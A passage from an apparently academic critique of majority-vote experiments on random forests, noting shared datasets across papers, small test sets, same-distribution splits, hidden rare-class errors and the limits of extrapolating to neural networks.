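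The experiments use many of the same datasets. All 12 of Leblanc and Germain's datasets are among the 15 that Bastian and colleagues used, and ten of them are among Masegosa and colleagues' 17. Agreement between the papers is therefore weaker evidence than the number of datasets suggests. Some of the datasets are also very small. A test set containing a fifth of Haberman has about 61 patients, so a test error of 26.5% has a standard error of almost six percentage points in a single run.

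Random splits guarantee that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. Where a dataset came with separate training and test sets, Masegosa and colleagues merged and reshuffled them. Such experiments cannot show what happens to a vote or its certificate when the distribution changes. An average error rate can also hide failures on rare cases. In Shuttle, which has 58,000 examples, the rarest of the seven classes has only about a dozen, so a forest could get all of them wrong and still have an error of 0.02%.

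Experiments on forests support only limited conclusions about other models. Fully grown trees are ideal for voting because they take little compute to train, are inaccurate and are deliberately varied. A single tree errs on 18.7% of MNIST images, while an ordinary neural network errs on about 1.5%, so a vote of networks has far fewer errors to correct. Large models that start from the same pretrained weights may also share more of their mistakes than trees do. Experiments on forests cannot measure how much these shared mistakes would reduce the vote's advantage over the randomized rule.
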